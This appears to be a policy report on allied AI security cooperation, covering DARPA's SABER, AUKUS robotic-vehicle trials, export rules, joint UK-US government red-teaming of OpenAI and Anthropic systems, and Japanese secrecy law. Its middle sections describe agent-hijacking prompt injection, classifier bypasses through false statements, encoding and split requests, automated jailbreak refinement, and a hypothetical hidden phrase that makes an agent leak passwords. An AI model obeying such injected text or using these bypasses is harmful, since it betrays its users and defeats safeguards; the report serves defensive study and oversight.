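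The plan has four stages over 24 months. AFCEA, an American association for military communications and electronics, reported that the first four months were for planning. In the next stage, which lasts nine months, the teams hold four exercises in which they set baselines for attackers and defenders and repeatedly test uncrewed ground vehicles. The programme also covers aircraft. Repeated testing matters because a commander would learn little from a single test of a system whose software changes every few months.

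DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) limits the programme to discriminative AI, which sorts or detects things, and excludes language models, a narrower scope than the programme's name suggests. The programme does cover attacks on the software environment around a model. An army could learn from SABER how to hide a vehicle from a drone, but not whether hostile text could hijack the AI agent that summarises its intelligence reports.

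Progress has been slow. Proposals were due in May 2025, but Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract only the following February. In March, the same publication's *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) named Lockheed Martin as a second contractor and said the work concerned systems the armed forces could field within one to three years. If SABER's 24 months began with those contracts, it will end in early 2028, when some of these systems could already be in service. Public accounts describe plans and contracts but give no test results. DARPA's announcement also mentions no role for Britain or Canada, although work under the 2024 agreement would need a tested method of attacking battlefield AI.

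### TORVICE and the later AUKUS trials

In late 2023, the three AUKUS countries held a trial called TORVICE (Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in a Contested Environment) at the Cultana Training Area in South Australia. Britain and the United States brought robotic ground vehicles, and Australian scientists attacked them, according to US Indo-Pacific Command's *AUKUS Defense Scientists Test Robotic Vehicles* (2024).

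Some vehicles stood in for self-driving missile launchers, though none carried weapons. According to the Australian Department of Defence (2024), their tasks included long-range strikes, and the trial tested whether they could complete their missions and stay connected to their network. The UK government's *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration* mentions many missions, including route reconnaissance.

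The Australians used three kinds of attack:

- Electronic warfare, which can drown out the radio links between vehicles and their operators.
- Lasers, which can dazzle cameras and other optical sensors.
- Interference with position, navigation and timing, for example GPS. Jamming leaves a vehicle without a position, while a false signal can leave it confident of the wrong one.

The division of labour was sensible, since a team attacking another country's vehicles has less reason to hold back. But the governments published no measurements, so outsiders cannot find out how many missions failed, which attack did the most damage or whether the engineers fixed the problems they found. The attacks that the governments described targeted the vehicles' sensors, signals and links. None of the three accounts mentions an attempt to poison a model or fool it with an adversarial patch, so the trial is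 better evidence about jamming than about weaknesses specific to AI.

Later trials have been larger and have put more emphasis on using equipment together. The Australian Department of Defence's *Capability achievements* describes a July 2025 exercise in which the partners used AI on air, land and sea platforms to detect and delay a simulated amphibious landing at Shoalwater Bay, Queensland. Late that year, more than 200 people tested about 30 systems on Australia's east coast. In March 2026, the partners flew drones over Salisbury Plain in England and passed sensor data through a shared command hub in near real time. The department does not say that any of these systems faced electronic attack.

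Joint trials by the AUKUS partners (Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States) gave attackers more potential targets. In October 2024, operators in the United States controlled uncrewed systems off Australia, and operators in Australia controlled systems off the American coast. An intruder in one country's control room might therefore be able to send orders to another country's vehicles. In July 2025, the partners also put jointly developed AI on an Australian patrol aircraft to find submarines, using data from all three countries' sonobuoys, the floating listening devices that aircraft drop. If all three countries adopt the software, its flaws will affect all of them.

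### The American arms-export exemption

Companies supply most of this equipment and need legal permission to send it abroad. In the United States, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) govern exports of military hardware, technical data and expert help, so an American engineer may need a licence to email a design to Adelaide.

An exemption for Australia and Britain took effect on 1 September 2024. Under the US Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024), a transfer needs no licence if it meets these conditions:

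1. It goes to, or takes place within, Australia, Britain or the United States.
2. Every party is a registered American company, an American government body or an "authorised user" in one of the other two countries.
3. Its value stays below the level at which the State Department must notify Congress, and it does not involve making major military equipment abroad.
4. The item is not on the Excluded Technology List.

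Classified items also qualify if the parties follow national security rules. Britain and Australia have made matching changes to their own laws. More than 700 British and Australian entities had become authorised users by the time of the final rule in December 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). That rule also added a separate exemption for some equipment that supports the three countries' forces on deployment.

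Canada is outside the arrangement, although it is a full partner in the 2024 research agreement. It has an older exemption, but that covers only unclassified items. In reply to a request for equal treatment, the State Department said that Congress had not included Canada in the new law. A company sharing a classified AI tool with Dstl and DRDC might therefore need a licence for Canada but not for Britain. Other allies are further outside the arrangement. Norway agreed in December 2025 to run a joint anti-submarine fleet with Britain, but a British company would still need authorisation from Washington to pass American submarine-hunting software to the Norwegians.

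### Where AI falls

The Excluded Technology List follows the categories of American arms control, such as missiles, ships and military electronics. It has no separate entry for AI. Whether the list covers a model depends on the model's purpose, what it is built into and whether it is classified.

| Part of a joint project | Position under the exemption |
|---|---|
| Source code | No separate exclusion; the State Department deleted one it had proposed |
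| Flight controls for drones | Outside the missile exclusion |
| Flight controls for rockets | Excluded |
| Classified equipment that defeats jamming or other countermeasures | Excluded in most military electronics |
| Classified encryption equipment | Excluded |
| Anti-tamper features developed under a Pentagon protection plan | Excluded until installed in the product they protect |
| Classified payloads for underwater drones | Excluded |

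Unclassified software that helps a ground vehicle recognise a road would therefore normally qualify, but probably not if engineers adapted it to guide a rocket. Commercial frontier models are a different case, because the controls the United States applied to Anthropic's models in June 2026 were not arms-export rules of this kind.

The exclusions fall heavily on research into AI under attack. The most useful result of a trial like TORVICE would be to identify a jamming method that stops a particular vehicle, along with the fix. Governments tend to classify such findings, and a classified fix may count as an excluded countermeasure. A company could then send an ally the vehicle without a licence but need one to explain how to protect it. Defence ministries can exchange some material under government agreements that do not rely on ITAR, but the companies that have to build the fix may not be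 able to.

Hiring a foreign red team can raise the same difficulty. During the consultation on the final rule, a commenter described a hypothetical case in which the Australian defence department pays an American firm for advice on classified electronic equipment and supplies all the information the firm uses. The State Department answered that the exemption would not cover such classified services, even if no American data or hardware changed hands. It added that using classified information does not by itself make a service classified, which leaves some room for this kind of work.

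### Control against speed

Two commenters opposed the exemption outright because they feared unsecured trade in munitions. The State Department defends the exclusions on the grounds that a licence application lets officials check each party and consider whether the technology might leak to others. Under the exemption, the exporter decides whether an item qualifies, so a mistake may be discovered only after the item has been exported. This argument is strong for classified encryption, which cannot safely be used again once an enemy understands it, but less persuasive for an unclassified component that is on the list because it resembles missile technology.

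Critics say the list covers the wrong technologies. In Export Compliance Daily's *AUKUS Nations Should Exempt More Tech From Trade Controls, Researcher Says* (2025), the researcher Tom Corben calls it "an exemption from the exemption" that covers many of the technologies AUKUS most needs. Breaking Defense quoted a participant in the discussions with Washington who said the list could still be shorter and thought narrowing it would help joint work on autonomy and AI.

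The problem looks smaller in the State Department's figures. Over three months, the list ruled out the exemption for about 18 per cent of licence requests for Australia and Britain, and officials processed those requests in 16.6 days on average. A Reuters report carried by Fidelity, *AUKUS exemption to US defence trade controls doesn't cover nuclear subs*, said in April 2025 that 70 per cent of American defence exports to Australia previously subject to ITAR no longer needed a licence, but that the process for listed items remained lengthy. These descriptions may both be fair, because the official average leaves out the weeks a company spends preparing its application and the projects it never proposes. Counting requests also gives a routine spare part the same weight as software that a whole trial depends on.

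The list did not block the other 82 per cent of requests, so they are harder to explain. Some must have failed another condition, for instance because the recipient was not an authorised user. In other cases the exporter may have preferred a familiar procedure. The Australian Department of Defence's *Utilising licence free environment to support projects under AUKUS* (August 2026) urges companies to use the exemptions "consistently and confidently" instead of applying for licences by default. Companies' own caution therefore probably causes some of the delay.

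The final rule left the list unchanged, as DLA Piper's *Department of State publishes final rule finalizing AUKUS defense trade ITAR exemption* (2026) confirms, though the State Department has promised to review it every year for the first five years. In May 2026 the three defence ministers supported quick, practical steps to narrow the list, according to the Australian Submarine Agency's *AUKUS Defence Ministers' meeting held in Singapore*. At the same meeting they announced a joint project to build payloads for underwater drones, with the first deliveries due in 2027. Squire Patton Boggs' *AUKUS announces its first Pillar II signature project* (2026) notes that classified payloads of this type are on the list. The United States had not yet published an amendment on 1 June, when the law firm wrote.

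A shorter list would make security inside the companies more important. The United States Studies Centre's *Assessing defence trade control reforms in Australia and the United States* calls for a way to develop industrial security standards common to all three countries. A commenter on the final rule also asked for common cyber security standards, but the State Department replied that this was outside the rule's scope. Authorised users in Britain and Australia therefore follow their own country's security rules, even when they hold the same American software.

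## Joint testing of AI models by Britain and the United States, 2024–2025

A government that wants to test a frontier AI model has to ask the company that owns it. Britain and the United States have worked together on such testing since 2024 through two civilian institutes, which they had announced in November 2023.

The American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, signed a memorandum of understanding on the work of their countries' AI safety institutes on 1 April 2024. The US Department of Commerce said the two countries would align their scientific approaches and develop tests for models and agents. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop a shared method of evaluating models, jointly test at least one publicly accessible model, collaborate on research and explore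 staff exchanges.

They also intended to share information across all their work, as far as national laws and contracts allowed. Contracts matter because much of what the institutes learn belongs to companies, and the MoU would not override a developer's contract that forbade the British institute to pass on certain details. Later in 2024 the American institute signed its own agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), said it planned to work closely with the British institute in giving the companies feedback.

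Both institutes took their present names in 2025, and their stated purpose changed too. In 2024 the two governments spoke of "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. By September 2025, according to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), President Trump had told CAISI to work with American developers to protect the private sector from AI security risks, including malicious hackers. British ministries benefit from that work when they use the same products, but the mandate NIST described does not include protecting them. The tests probably changed less than the names, since the best-documented security study, on AI agent hijacking, came out in January 2025, before either institute was renamed.

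### The technology agreement of September 2025

The two governments signed a second MoU, the Technology Prosperity Deal, on 18 September 2025. It covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. Its AI provisions include joint scientific research, exports of American and British chips, data centres and models, and possible cooperation on secure AI infrastructure.

One provision of the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* gives the institutes a shared mission "to promote secure AI innovation" by working on measurement and standards, improving understanding of the most advanced models, and exchanging staff. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) describes this as strengthening and refocusing the partnership. The provision includes neither a promise of a joint test nor the earlier commitment to share information. But the governments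 agreed that the deal would not affect existing agreements, so the plans of 2024 remained in place.

The deal is not legally binding and commits neither government to spend money. It takes effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a separate trade agreement, the Economic Prosperity Deal. The governments did not define substantive progress or set a date for it, so either could say that there had been too little.

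The United States suspended the deal within three months. According to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses 'historic' technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025), officials confirmed the suspension on 15 December, and the British side said that the Americans wanted concessions in areas of trade outside technology. Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, cited the trade condition the next day. In a statement quoted in News Central TV's *UK Seeks Talks After US Halts Tech Deal*, he said he hoped to resume work once Britain had made substantial progress on its trade commitments.

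The deal has since recovered only partly. Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, cites a Financial Times report that talks restarted in February 2026. In late October she described the disputes over British online safety rules and Britain's 2 per cent tax on the revenue of large digital companies as still unresolved. Kanishka Narayan, a British minister, had told MPs in January that he looked forward to resuming work, according to Parallel Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026). In April he said that the governments were discussing how to run the joint initiatives and when to deliver them. An MP then asked about progress on the ministerial working group that the deal provides for. The reply of 5 June, in the UK Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026), mentioned continuing ministerial discussions but not whether the group existed.

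Neither Kratsios nor Narayan mentioned a halt to the institutes' testing. The companies' agreements with the institutes are separate from the trade deal, so testing could continue while the governments argued about farm produce and taxes. But the governments had added the institutes' partnership to a wider bargain, which gave Washington a way to hold up part of a security relationship during a trade dispute.

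### How the institutes test a system

Joint testing took several forms. In the agent-hijacking study, British and American testers wrote attacks together. At Anthropic, both institutes examined successive versions of the same safeguard. At OpenAI in 2025, CAISI tested the security of an AI agent, while UK AISI tested safeguards against biological misuse.

OpenAI and Anthropic gave the institutes considerably more access than an ordinary customer has, as described in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). A customer sees little beyond a model's answers, so an institute with only a customer's account would spend much of its time guessing how the safeguards work.

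| What the company provided | Provider | How it helps the testers |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards still in development | Both | They can find faults before customers depend on the safeguard |
| Models without some or all of their guardrails | Both | They can see what a successful attack would yield, and start with an easier target |
| Internal rules on forbidden content | Both | They know which requests the safeguards are supposed to stop |
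| Reasoning of the models that monitor conversations | OpenAI | They can see why a monitor missed something |
| Scores from the filters | Anthropic | They can tell whether a blocked attack came close to succeeding |
| Accounts exempt from bans | OpenAI | They can continue after attempts that would get a customer expelled |

The OpenAI entries describe what UK AISI received for its work on biological misuse. To test the agent, CAISI used early access to help understand its design and later attacked the released version.

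The institutes' staff design the attacks, some by hand and some with software that repeatedly alters a weak attack until it works. Success is easy to judge when the attack tries to hijack an agent, because the agent either carries out the attacker's task or doesn't. It is harder to judge for a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, because the model may appear to comply but give a useless answer. Testers particularly look for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests, because these usually expose a gap in the safeguard itself rather than a single bad answer that the company can block.

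The testers report their findings to the developer, which changes the system and lets them attack it again. OpenAI staff met UK AISI staff about once a week between May and August 2025, and used the results to build special configurations for further tests. Anthropic was in daily contact with the institutes during critical phases. After several rounds, the testers know the system well enough to find faults that a single test before release would probably miss.

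### The agent-hijacking study of January 2025

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, NIST's report on this study, describes the tests in enough detail for outsiders to follow. Hijacking is prompt injection against an agent.

The American institute used AgentDojo, a free test framework from researchers at ETH Zurich. It provides four simulated settings (an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack), each with tools for the agent. In every scenario, the agent receives a legitimate task and comes across material containing an attack. The hijacking succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task.

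The agent ran on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024. The model was expected to be hard to attack, because AgentDojo's earlier results had placed it among the best at resisting such attacks. The strongest of the framework's existing attacks worked 11 per cent of the time.

The American institute then organised a red-teaming exercise with its British counterpart to write attacks specifically for this model. The testers developed the attacks on a random selection of the office tasks and measured them on others they had set aside. Without that separation, they might have produced attacks that worked only on the tasks used to develop them. The best new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so a real attacker might succeed without knowing much about the victim's system.

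Both measurements used the same model. The 11 per cent figure measured how well the agent resisted old attacks, so a ministry that had bought the agent because of that figure would have known very little about how it would fare against an attacker who studied it. NIST did not report what an American team would have achieved alone, so the comparison cannot show how much the British testers added.

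The American institute also wrote new tasks for the attacker: running a program from an untrusted address, stealing large amounts of user data, and sending personalised phishing emails to the user's contacts. It frequently got the agent to carry them out. Across a set of five tasks, from sending a harmless email to holding the user's files to ransom, the average success rate was 57 per cent, but rates varied widely between tasks. Getting the agent to run a malicious script worked often and could make many other attacks possible. Large-scale data theft worked less often, but NIST warned against ignoring it because one success could do serious damage.

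Most evaluations try each attack once, although a model may respond differently each time. The testers therefore repeated each attack 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent. If every attempt had had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of the 25 would work would have been

1 − 0.43^25

or practically 100 per cent. The lower measured figure suggests that the agent was easy to hijack in some cases and resisted every attempt in about a fifth of them. Its resistance in those cases must usually have been strong, since even a 10 per cent chance per attempt would have given the attacker about a 93 per cent chance over 25. An organisation could use such results to decide which tasks to give an agent, provided that it looked at each task separately.

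An attacker who only has to send an email can realistically try 25 times, though someone might notice the earlier attempts. The study is also limited because it tested one model, which Anthropic has long since replaced, in simulated settings. The 81 per cent figure is for the strongest attack. The success rates therefore don't apply to present systems, though the lesson about testing only old attacks still holds.

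The institute released its additions to the framework as NIST's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, so anyone can rerun or extend the tests. A year later NIST still described hijacking as a key area of CAISI's work. The UK Parliament (2026) has since published a minister's answer crediting UK AISI with the largest red-teaming study of AI agents so far, which found tens of thousands of vulnerabilities. That total is hard to interpret without knowing how many were variations on the same fault, but it suggests that the problem extends well beyond one model. The May 2026 joint guidance on agents addressed the problem mainly by limiting what an agent may do.

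### The tests of OpenAI and Anthropic systems

In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a commercial product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and found two previously unknown security flaws. Under certain conditions, the flaws could have let a skilled attacker remotely control the systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

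CAISI at first thought that attackers could not use the flaws because of OpenAI's other protections. It then got past those protections by combining the flaws with an agent-hijacking attack, and the full sequence worked about half the time. A conventional security team might have dismissed the flaws, and a team that knew only about language models might never have found them. CAISI had specialists in both fields, and it also used ChatGPT Agent itself to help look for flaws.

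OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving CAISI's report, but did not say how long they had been in the product.

UK AISI's work took longer. From May 2025 it tried to get past the safeguards that stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping someone develop a biological weapon. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to product changes, others to changes in how OpenAI enforces its rules or to further training of the filters. UK AISI also found settings that let harmful material through unchecked. The testers could find these faults only by examining the whole product, because there can be gaps between components that each work properly. OpenAI gave no repair times for these faults, so the one-day fix may not be typical.

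According to OpenAI, UK AISI judged the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. Finding a universal jailbreak now took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, which would probably have got a real attacker banned. UK AISI could continue because OpenAI had switched off the bans. A lone amateur would probably lose the account, but bans offer less protection against a state, which could spread its attempts over many accounts, as American agencies accuse Chinese developers of doing for distillation.

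Both institutes tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to detect attempts to get forbidden help from a model. Some were versions for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, tested before release. The testers bypassed early versions entirely by inserting certain false statements into a conversation. Other attacks disguised harmful requests by encoding them or breaking them into innocent-looking pieces. The testers also built a system that automatically improved a weak jailbreak until it became a universal one.

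Anthropic patched the first of these weaknesses. It responded to one universal jailbreak by redesigning the safeguard, because a narrow patch would have left it vulnerable to related attacks. When it published its account in September, it was still using the automated system's jailbreak to improve its defences. It did not report how long the repairs took.

Both companies said that unusual access had made the tests more productive, and OpenAI acknowledged that some faults would have been much harder to find without it. The tests therefore give some idea of what a determined state might eventually manage, perhaps with an insider's help. They do not measure how easily an ordinary criminal could break the systems, but that is less useful for allied governments to know.

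### Who wrote the public record

The strongest evidence that government testing added to the company's own comes from OpenAI, which had little reason to exaggerate its faults. The two institutes found problems that needed fixing even though OpenAI already had its own testers and outside specialists, whose work on the biological safeguards included more than 5,000 hours of testing.

Most of the public detail about the 2025 tests, however, comes from the two companies. Both published their accounts on 12 September, six days before the governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal. NIST and UK AISI issued short statements that referred readers to the companies' posts. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* does not include even its favourable judgement of OpenAI's safeguards, which appears in OpenAI's post. The companies were right to withhold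 details that would help attackers, but they also left out less sensitive information, such as how many faults were serious and how many remained unresolved. Another allied government deciding whether to use these products would have to ask for that information privately.

Anthropic attributes its findings to "government red-teamers" without saying which institute found what, so outsiders cannot tell whether the second institute found many faults that the first had missed. Having two institutes helped most clearly at OpenAI, where they divided the work and each contributed expertise that the other's test did not require.

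The published findings mostly concern how models and their safeguards behave in use. Neither company reported that an institute had tried to steal weights from its servers, bribe its staff or find a backdoor left by poisoned training data. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent could have harmed the agent's users but would not have given anyone a copy of the model. A developer could fix every fault in these reports and still be vulnerable to many of the 38 ways of stealing model weights that RAND identified.

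All of this access was voluntary, and a company can work with one institute and not the other. In 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from British testers before its release. As eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out, UK AISI can still find problems in a model after launch, but too late for the developer to change the safeguards before anyone relies on them.

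## Japan and the rules for sharing secrets

If American testers found a flaw in an AI model that was too sensitive to publish, they could warn Britain through channels that the Five Eyes countries built over decades. Japan, a US treaty ally outside the Five Eyes, has laid much of the groundwork for such sharing more recently, partly under American pressure. Nearly all of this work concerns government secrets and computer networks in general, but the same rules would apply to a classified warning about an AI model.

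### The intrusion of 2020

In the autumn of 2020 the NSA discovered that Chinese military hackers had broken into Japan's classified defence networks. The public learned of it in August 2023, from a Washington Post investigation that Stars and Stripes (2023) republished. The Post interviewed a dozen unnamed current and former American and Japanese officials. Three former senior American officials said the hackers had deep, persistent access and seemed to be after anything they could get, including military plans and assessments of Japan's weaknesses. The account describes conventional espionage, with no role for AI.

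General Paul Nakasone, who led the NSA and US Cyber Command, flew to Tokyo with Matthew Pottinger, the deputy national security adviser. They briefed the defence minister, who arranged for them to tell the prime minister. They went home thinking they had made their point, but in early 2021 the hackers were still in the networks.

Cyber Command then offered to send a team to assess the damage and start removing the malware, as it had done for Ukraine and Lithuania. The Japanese "were uncomfortable having another country's military on their networks", a former American military official said. As a compromise, Japanese commercial firms looked for the weaknesses, and an American team reviewed their results and advised on repairs. This kept foreign personnel off the networks but made the Americans dependent on what the firms found.

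That autumn Washington obtained new information showing that Japan had made little progress. Anne Neuberger, the White House official responsible for cyber security, went to Tokyo in November 2021. She asked Japan to act on the breach but, to protect intelligence sources, could not say how the United States knew about it. She hinted that the Americans were not inside Japan's networks, but her hosts had some reason to wonder, since WikiLeaks had revealed in 2015 that the NSA spied on 35 Japanese targets, including cabinet members.

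Lloyd Austin, then US defence secretary, indicated that data-sharing for advanced joint operations could slow down if Japan did not secure its networks better. Japan planned to spend $7 billion on cyber security over five years and to quadruple its military cyber force to 4,000 people.

Both governments played the matter down in public. Japan's chief spokesperson said on 8 August 2023 that he could not confirm whether any security information had leaked, according to Rappler. The Pentagon said the same day that it was "confident" about sharing intelligence with Japan (The Japan Times, 2023). It is unclear from these statements how much the hackers took.

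### Who may see what

Japan's 2013 state secrets law covers defence, diplomacy, espionage and counter-terrorism. According to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2024), it protects only highly sensitive information and leaves out a lower, "confidential" tier. A second law now covers that tier for economic security. The Diet passed it in May 2024, and the clearance system started on 16 May 2025, according to the Associated Press of Pakistan's *Japan launches economic security clearance system amid privacy woes*.

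Japan's *Act on the Protection and the Utilization of Critical Economic Security Information* (2024, translated by Japanese Law Translation) applies to essential public services and to supply chains for critical products, including computer programs. A ministry may classify unpublished information about how to protect these, their vulnerabilities or related innovative technologies if a leak could damage national security. It may also classify information that foreign governments have given Japan in connection with protecting them. The definitions do not name AI, but The Asia Business Daily's *Japan Implements Economic Security Information Handler Evaluation System* lists it among the sectors concerned, along with electricity, telecommunications, finance and semiconductors. Unpublished information about a serious flaw in an AI model that helps run a power grid would probably qualify.

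Officials and company employees need a security clearance, an official finding that they are unlikely to leak secrets, before they handle this material. Investigators look into seven matters:

- links to espionage or terrorism, including the names, addresses and nationalities of close relatives and anyone the person lives with
- criminal and disciplinary records
- past mishandling of information
- drug use
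- mental disorders
- drinking
- debts and other financial circumstances

The person must consent before being vetted. A clearance lasts up to ten years, and anyone who fails the vetting may file a complaint. Ministers and certain other senior politicians are exempt from vetting. Someone who handles the information and leaks it faces up to five years in prison, a fine of up to 5 million yen, or both. A negligent leak can bring a year in prison.

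Critics of the law object that the background checks invade people's privacy. The checks require a worker's consent, but the government tells the employer if the worker refuses. Although the employer is allowed to use that fact only to protect the secrets, an engineer whose job depends on access may not feel free to say no.

Clearances would not have kept the Chinese hackers out in 2020, because they reduce the risk that a trusted person gives secrets away and the hackers broke into the computers. The 2013 law already protected defence secrets, so the intrusion did not expose a gap in their coverage. The new law mainly benefits companies and civilian ministries, which can now receive secrets that an ally would previously have had reason to withhold.

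The other law of May 2025, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls the Cyber Response Capability Strengthening Act, provides for "active cyber defence". The British Chamber of Commerce in Japan's *Japan Cyber Briefing* explains the term as "detecting, disrupting and neutralising cyber-attacks". The Washington Post described the idea, when it was still only part of Japan's security strategy, as a form of hacking for defensive purposes. The state can try to disable a hostile server as well as block traffic from it. How Japan uses this power matters to its allies because attackers often work through hijacked or rented machines in other countries. If Japan disabled a server in Britain without warning, it might destroy evidence that British investigators needed or alert an intruder they were watching.

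### Originator control

Japan's information-security agreements with the United States and Britain date from 2007 and 2013 respectively, long before either 2025 reform. The central rule of both is originator control, which means that the state that supplied a secret decides who else may have it. The *Agreement Concerning Security Measures For The Protection Of Classified Military Information* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2007) requires Japan to get written American approval before passing an American secret to any government, company or person of a third country. Japan also needs approval to use the secret for a new purpose. The United States has the same duties towards Japanese secrets.

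Originator control makes a state more willing to share secrets, because it knows that an ally will not pass them to someone the state trusts less. But it causes delay when several allies face the same danger. Japan could not forward an American warning to Britain without American permission, even if it knew that British systems had the same fault.

Officials of any rank may see a secret only if they have both a clearance and a duty that requires access. Japan must assure the United States of both before an American representative hands the material over. The material travels through government channels. Before giving it to a contractor, a ministry must make sure that the contractor's premises are secure and its staff cleared, and it must inspect the premises regularly. If a secret leaks, or may have leaked, the recipient must tell the originator immediately and investigate. The agreement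 would therefore have required Japan to report any suspected loss of American secrets in the 2020 intrusion, but not losses of its own secrets.

The British agreement, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Agreement on the Security of Information*, follows the same pattern, with two differences that would matter for AI. It covers any classified information that needs protection for national security, while the American agreement covers only "defense-related" information. A classified British report on a flaw in a banking model would therefore fall under the British agreement more easily. The British agreement also requires anything a contractor produces using a secret to keep the same classification. If a Japanese company wrote a fix based on such a report, the fix could become a secret that the company could not give to its other customers.

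Britain and Japan also have to translate each other's classification labels. Under the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Protocol amending the Agreement on the Security of information* (2015), Britain has no equivalent of Hi, the lowest Japanese level, and must protect Hi material as UK SECRET. Japan normally treats Britain's OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE material as Hi. Both rules favour stronger protection, so a document may become harder to circulate once it crosses the border.

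### Newer agreements with Britain and the United States

The *Japan-UK Strategic Cyber Partnership* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2026), launched on 31 January 2026, upgraded a 2023 arrangement. *What Next for the UK–Japan Cyber Partnership?*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, had found that the earlier arrangement gained momentum and produced practical activities in its first year.

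The two governments intend to share intelligence on cyber threats, publicly attribute attacks together and support each other during destructive incidents. They also plan to exchange advice on protecting infrastructure and supply chains, align standards, and cooperate on training and "emerging technologies", which is the closest the text comes to mentioning AI. The two foreign ministries run the partnership through a regular dialogue, and an action plan is supposed to supply the detail. The partnership creates no legal obligations.

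A later document, the UK government's *UK-Japan Frontier Technology Partnership*, covers AI. The prime ministers signed it on 14 June 2026. Japan's AI Safety Institute and UK AISI are to deepen their work on the science of AI evaluation through an international network of testing bodies, and the governments agreed to set up a high-level dialogue on AI. The partnership, too, is non-binding. This evaluation work can mostly proceed without classified material, so the institutes need not wait for staff with security clearance.

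Japan and the United States signed the *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (Cabinet Office of Japan, 2025) on 28 October 2025. On AI, the two governments intend to promote exports of each other's chips, models and software, enforce and strengthen controls on sensitive technology, and make the AI supply chain more resilient. (Japan also joined Pax Silica, an American-led grouping on AI supply chains.) Japan's AI Safety Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, are to work on measurement, industry standards and a better understanding of advanced models. The memorandum does not commit either government to joint tests, early access to models or exchanges of secrets.

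Like its British counterpart, the memorandum is not legally binding and commits no money, but it took effect when it was signed and does not depend on a trade agreement. If either side gives notice to leave and they cannot agree on a date, cooperation ends 180 days later. Japan therefore has slightly better protection on paper than Britain against a sudden halt. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strengthens U.S.-Japan Alliance* (2026) mentions continuing cooperation on biotechnology and pharmaceutical supply chains under the deal.

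### Access to Mythos

The most useful thing Japan obtained in 2026 was access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which came by another route. Anthropic had limited the model, which is very good at finding security flaws, to some technology companies and financial institutions. During a visit that ended on 13 May, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Japan's government and financial institutions would get it within two weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Japan government to get access to Anthropic’s latest AI*. They got access soon afterwards. Japan Today's *Gov't, banks given access to latest Anthropic AI model for security* also reports that major Japanese banks had received OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, considered similarly capable, shortly before.

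Japan was in a hurry because it expected attackers to have such models too. A working group of banks, officials and Anthropic's Japanese unit considered shutting down financial systems if an attacker's AI found more flaws than a bank could patch (Jiji Press, *Japan Eyes Financial System Shutdown in Mythos Attack*). In June the head of the banking lobby warned that lenders might have to suspend cash machines and online banking (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan bank lobby warns of potential service disruptions due to AI-enabled cyberattacks*, 2026). By August Japanese banks were working with Google and Anthropic to use frontier models in their defences (Amari, *Banks in Japan Turn to AI for Cyberdefense*, 2026).

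None of the reports on Mythos mentions a clearance or an information-security agreement. A company's decision, backed by an American cabinet member, was enough to grant access. This was much faster than reforming Japan's secrecy laws, but the reports mention no commitment that the access would last. A bank with a Mythos account can search its own systems for flaws, but the account doesn't give it access to what American intelligence knows about flaws in Mythos itself.

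### How a warning could get stuck

Suppose the NSA intercepts an adversary's messages and learns that a certain phrase, hidden in a document, makes a widely used American AI model reveal any passwords it can access. A Japanese power company uses the model in an agent that reads maintenance reports. The rules described above would apply in this case.

The NSA may withhold the warning if it decides that sharing it would expose the interception. No agreement obliges it to share. If it wants to share, its lawyers have to consider whether a flaw in a power company's software is "defense-related". They could probably argue that it is if the company supplies a military base. A report from CAISI, a civilian body, might fit the agreement less well, and CAISI may also owe confidentiality to the model's developer.

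In Tokyo, the report can go only to officials with the right clearance and a need to see it. The person who understands it best may work at Japan's AI Safety Institute and lack clearance. The receiving ministry must also decide which Japanese secrecy law applies. If it classifies the report under the new economic-security law, any other ministry holding a copy needs the receiving ministry's consent before passing it on.

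If the NSA sent the report for government use only, Japan must ask for written permission before using it to warn the power company. The ministry can give the company the report only under a contract, and only if the company has secure facilities and cleared staff. A company that has not prepared cannot arrange this in an afternoon. Even after the company receives the report, its cleared security manager may be unable to tell the engineer who runs the agent, or the British firm that maintains the agent, since a British firm counts as a third-country recipient.

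If the American permission, the Japanese classification and the company's paperwork each took two days, the warning would arrive after six days, but attackers may now need only hours to exploit a new flaw. The Japanese company also cannot repair the model, so it can only keep passwords out of the agent's reach or switch the agent off.

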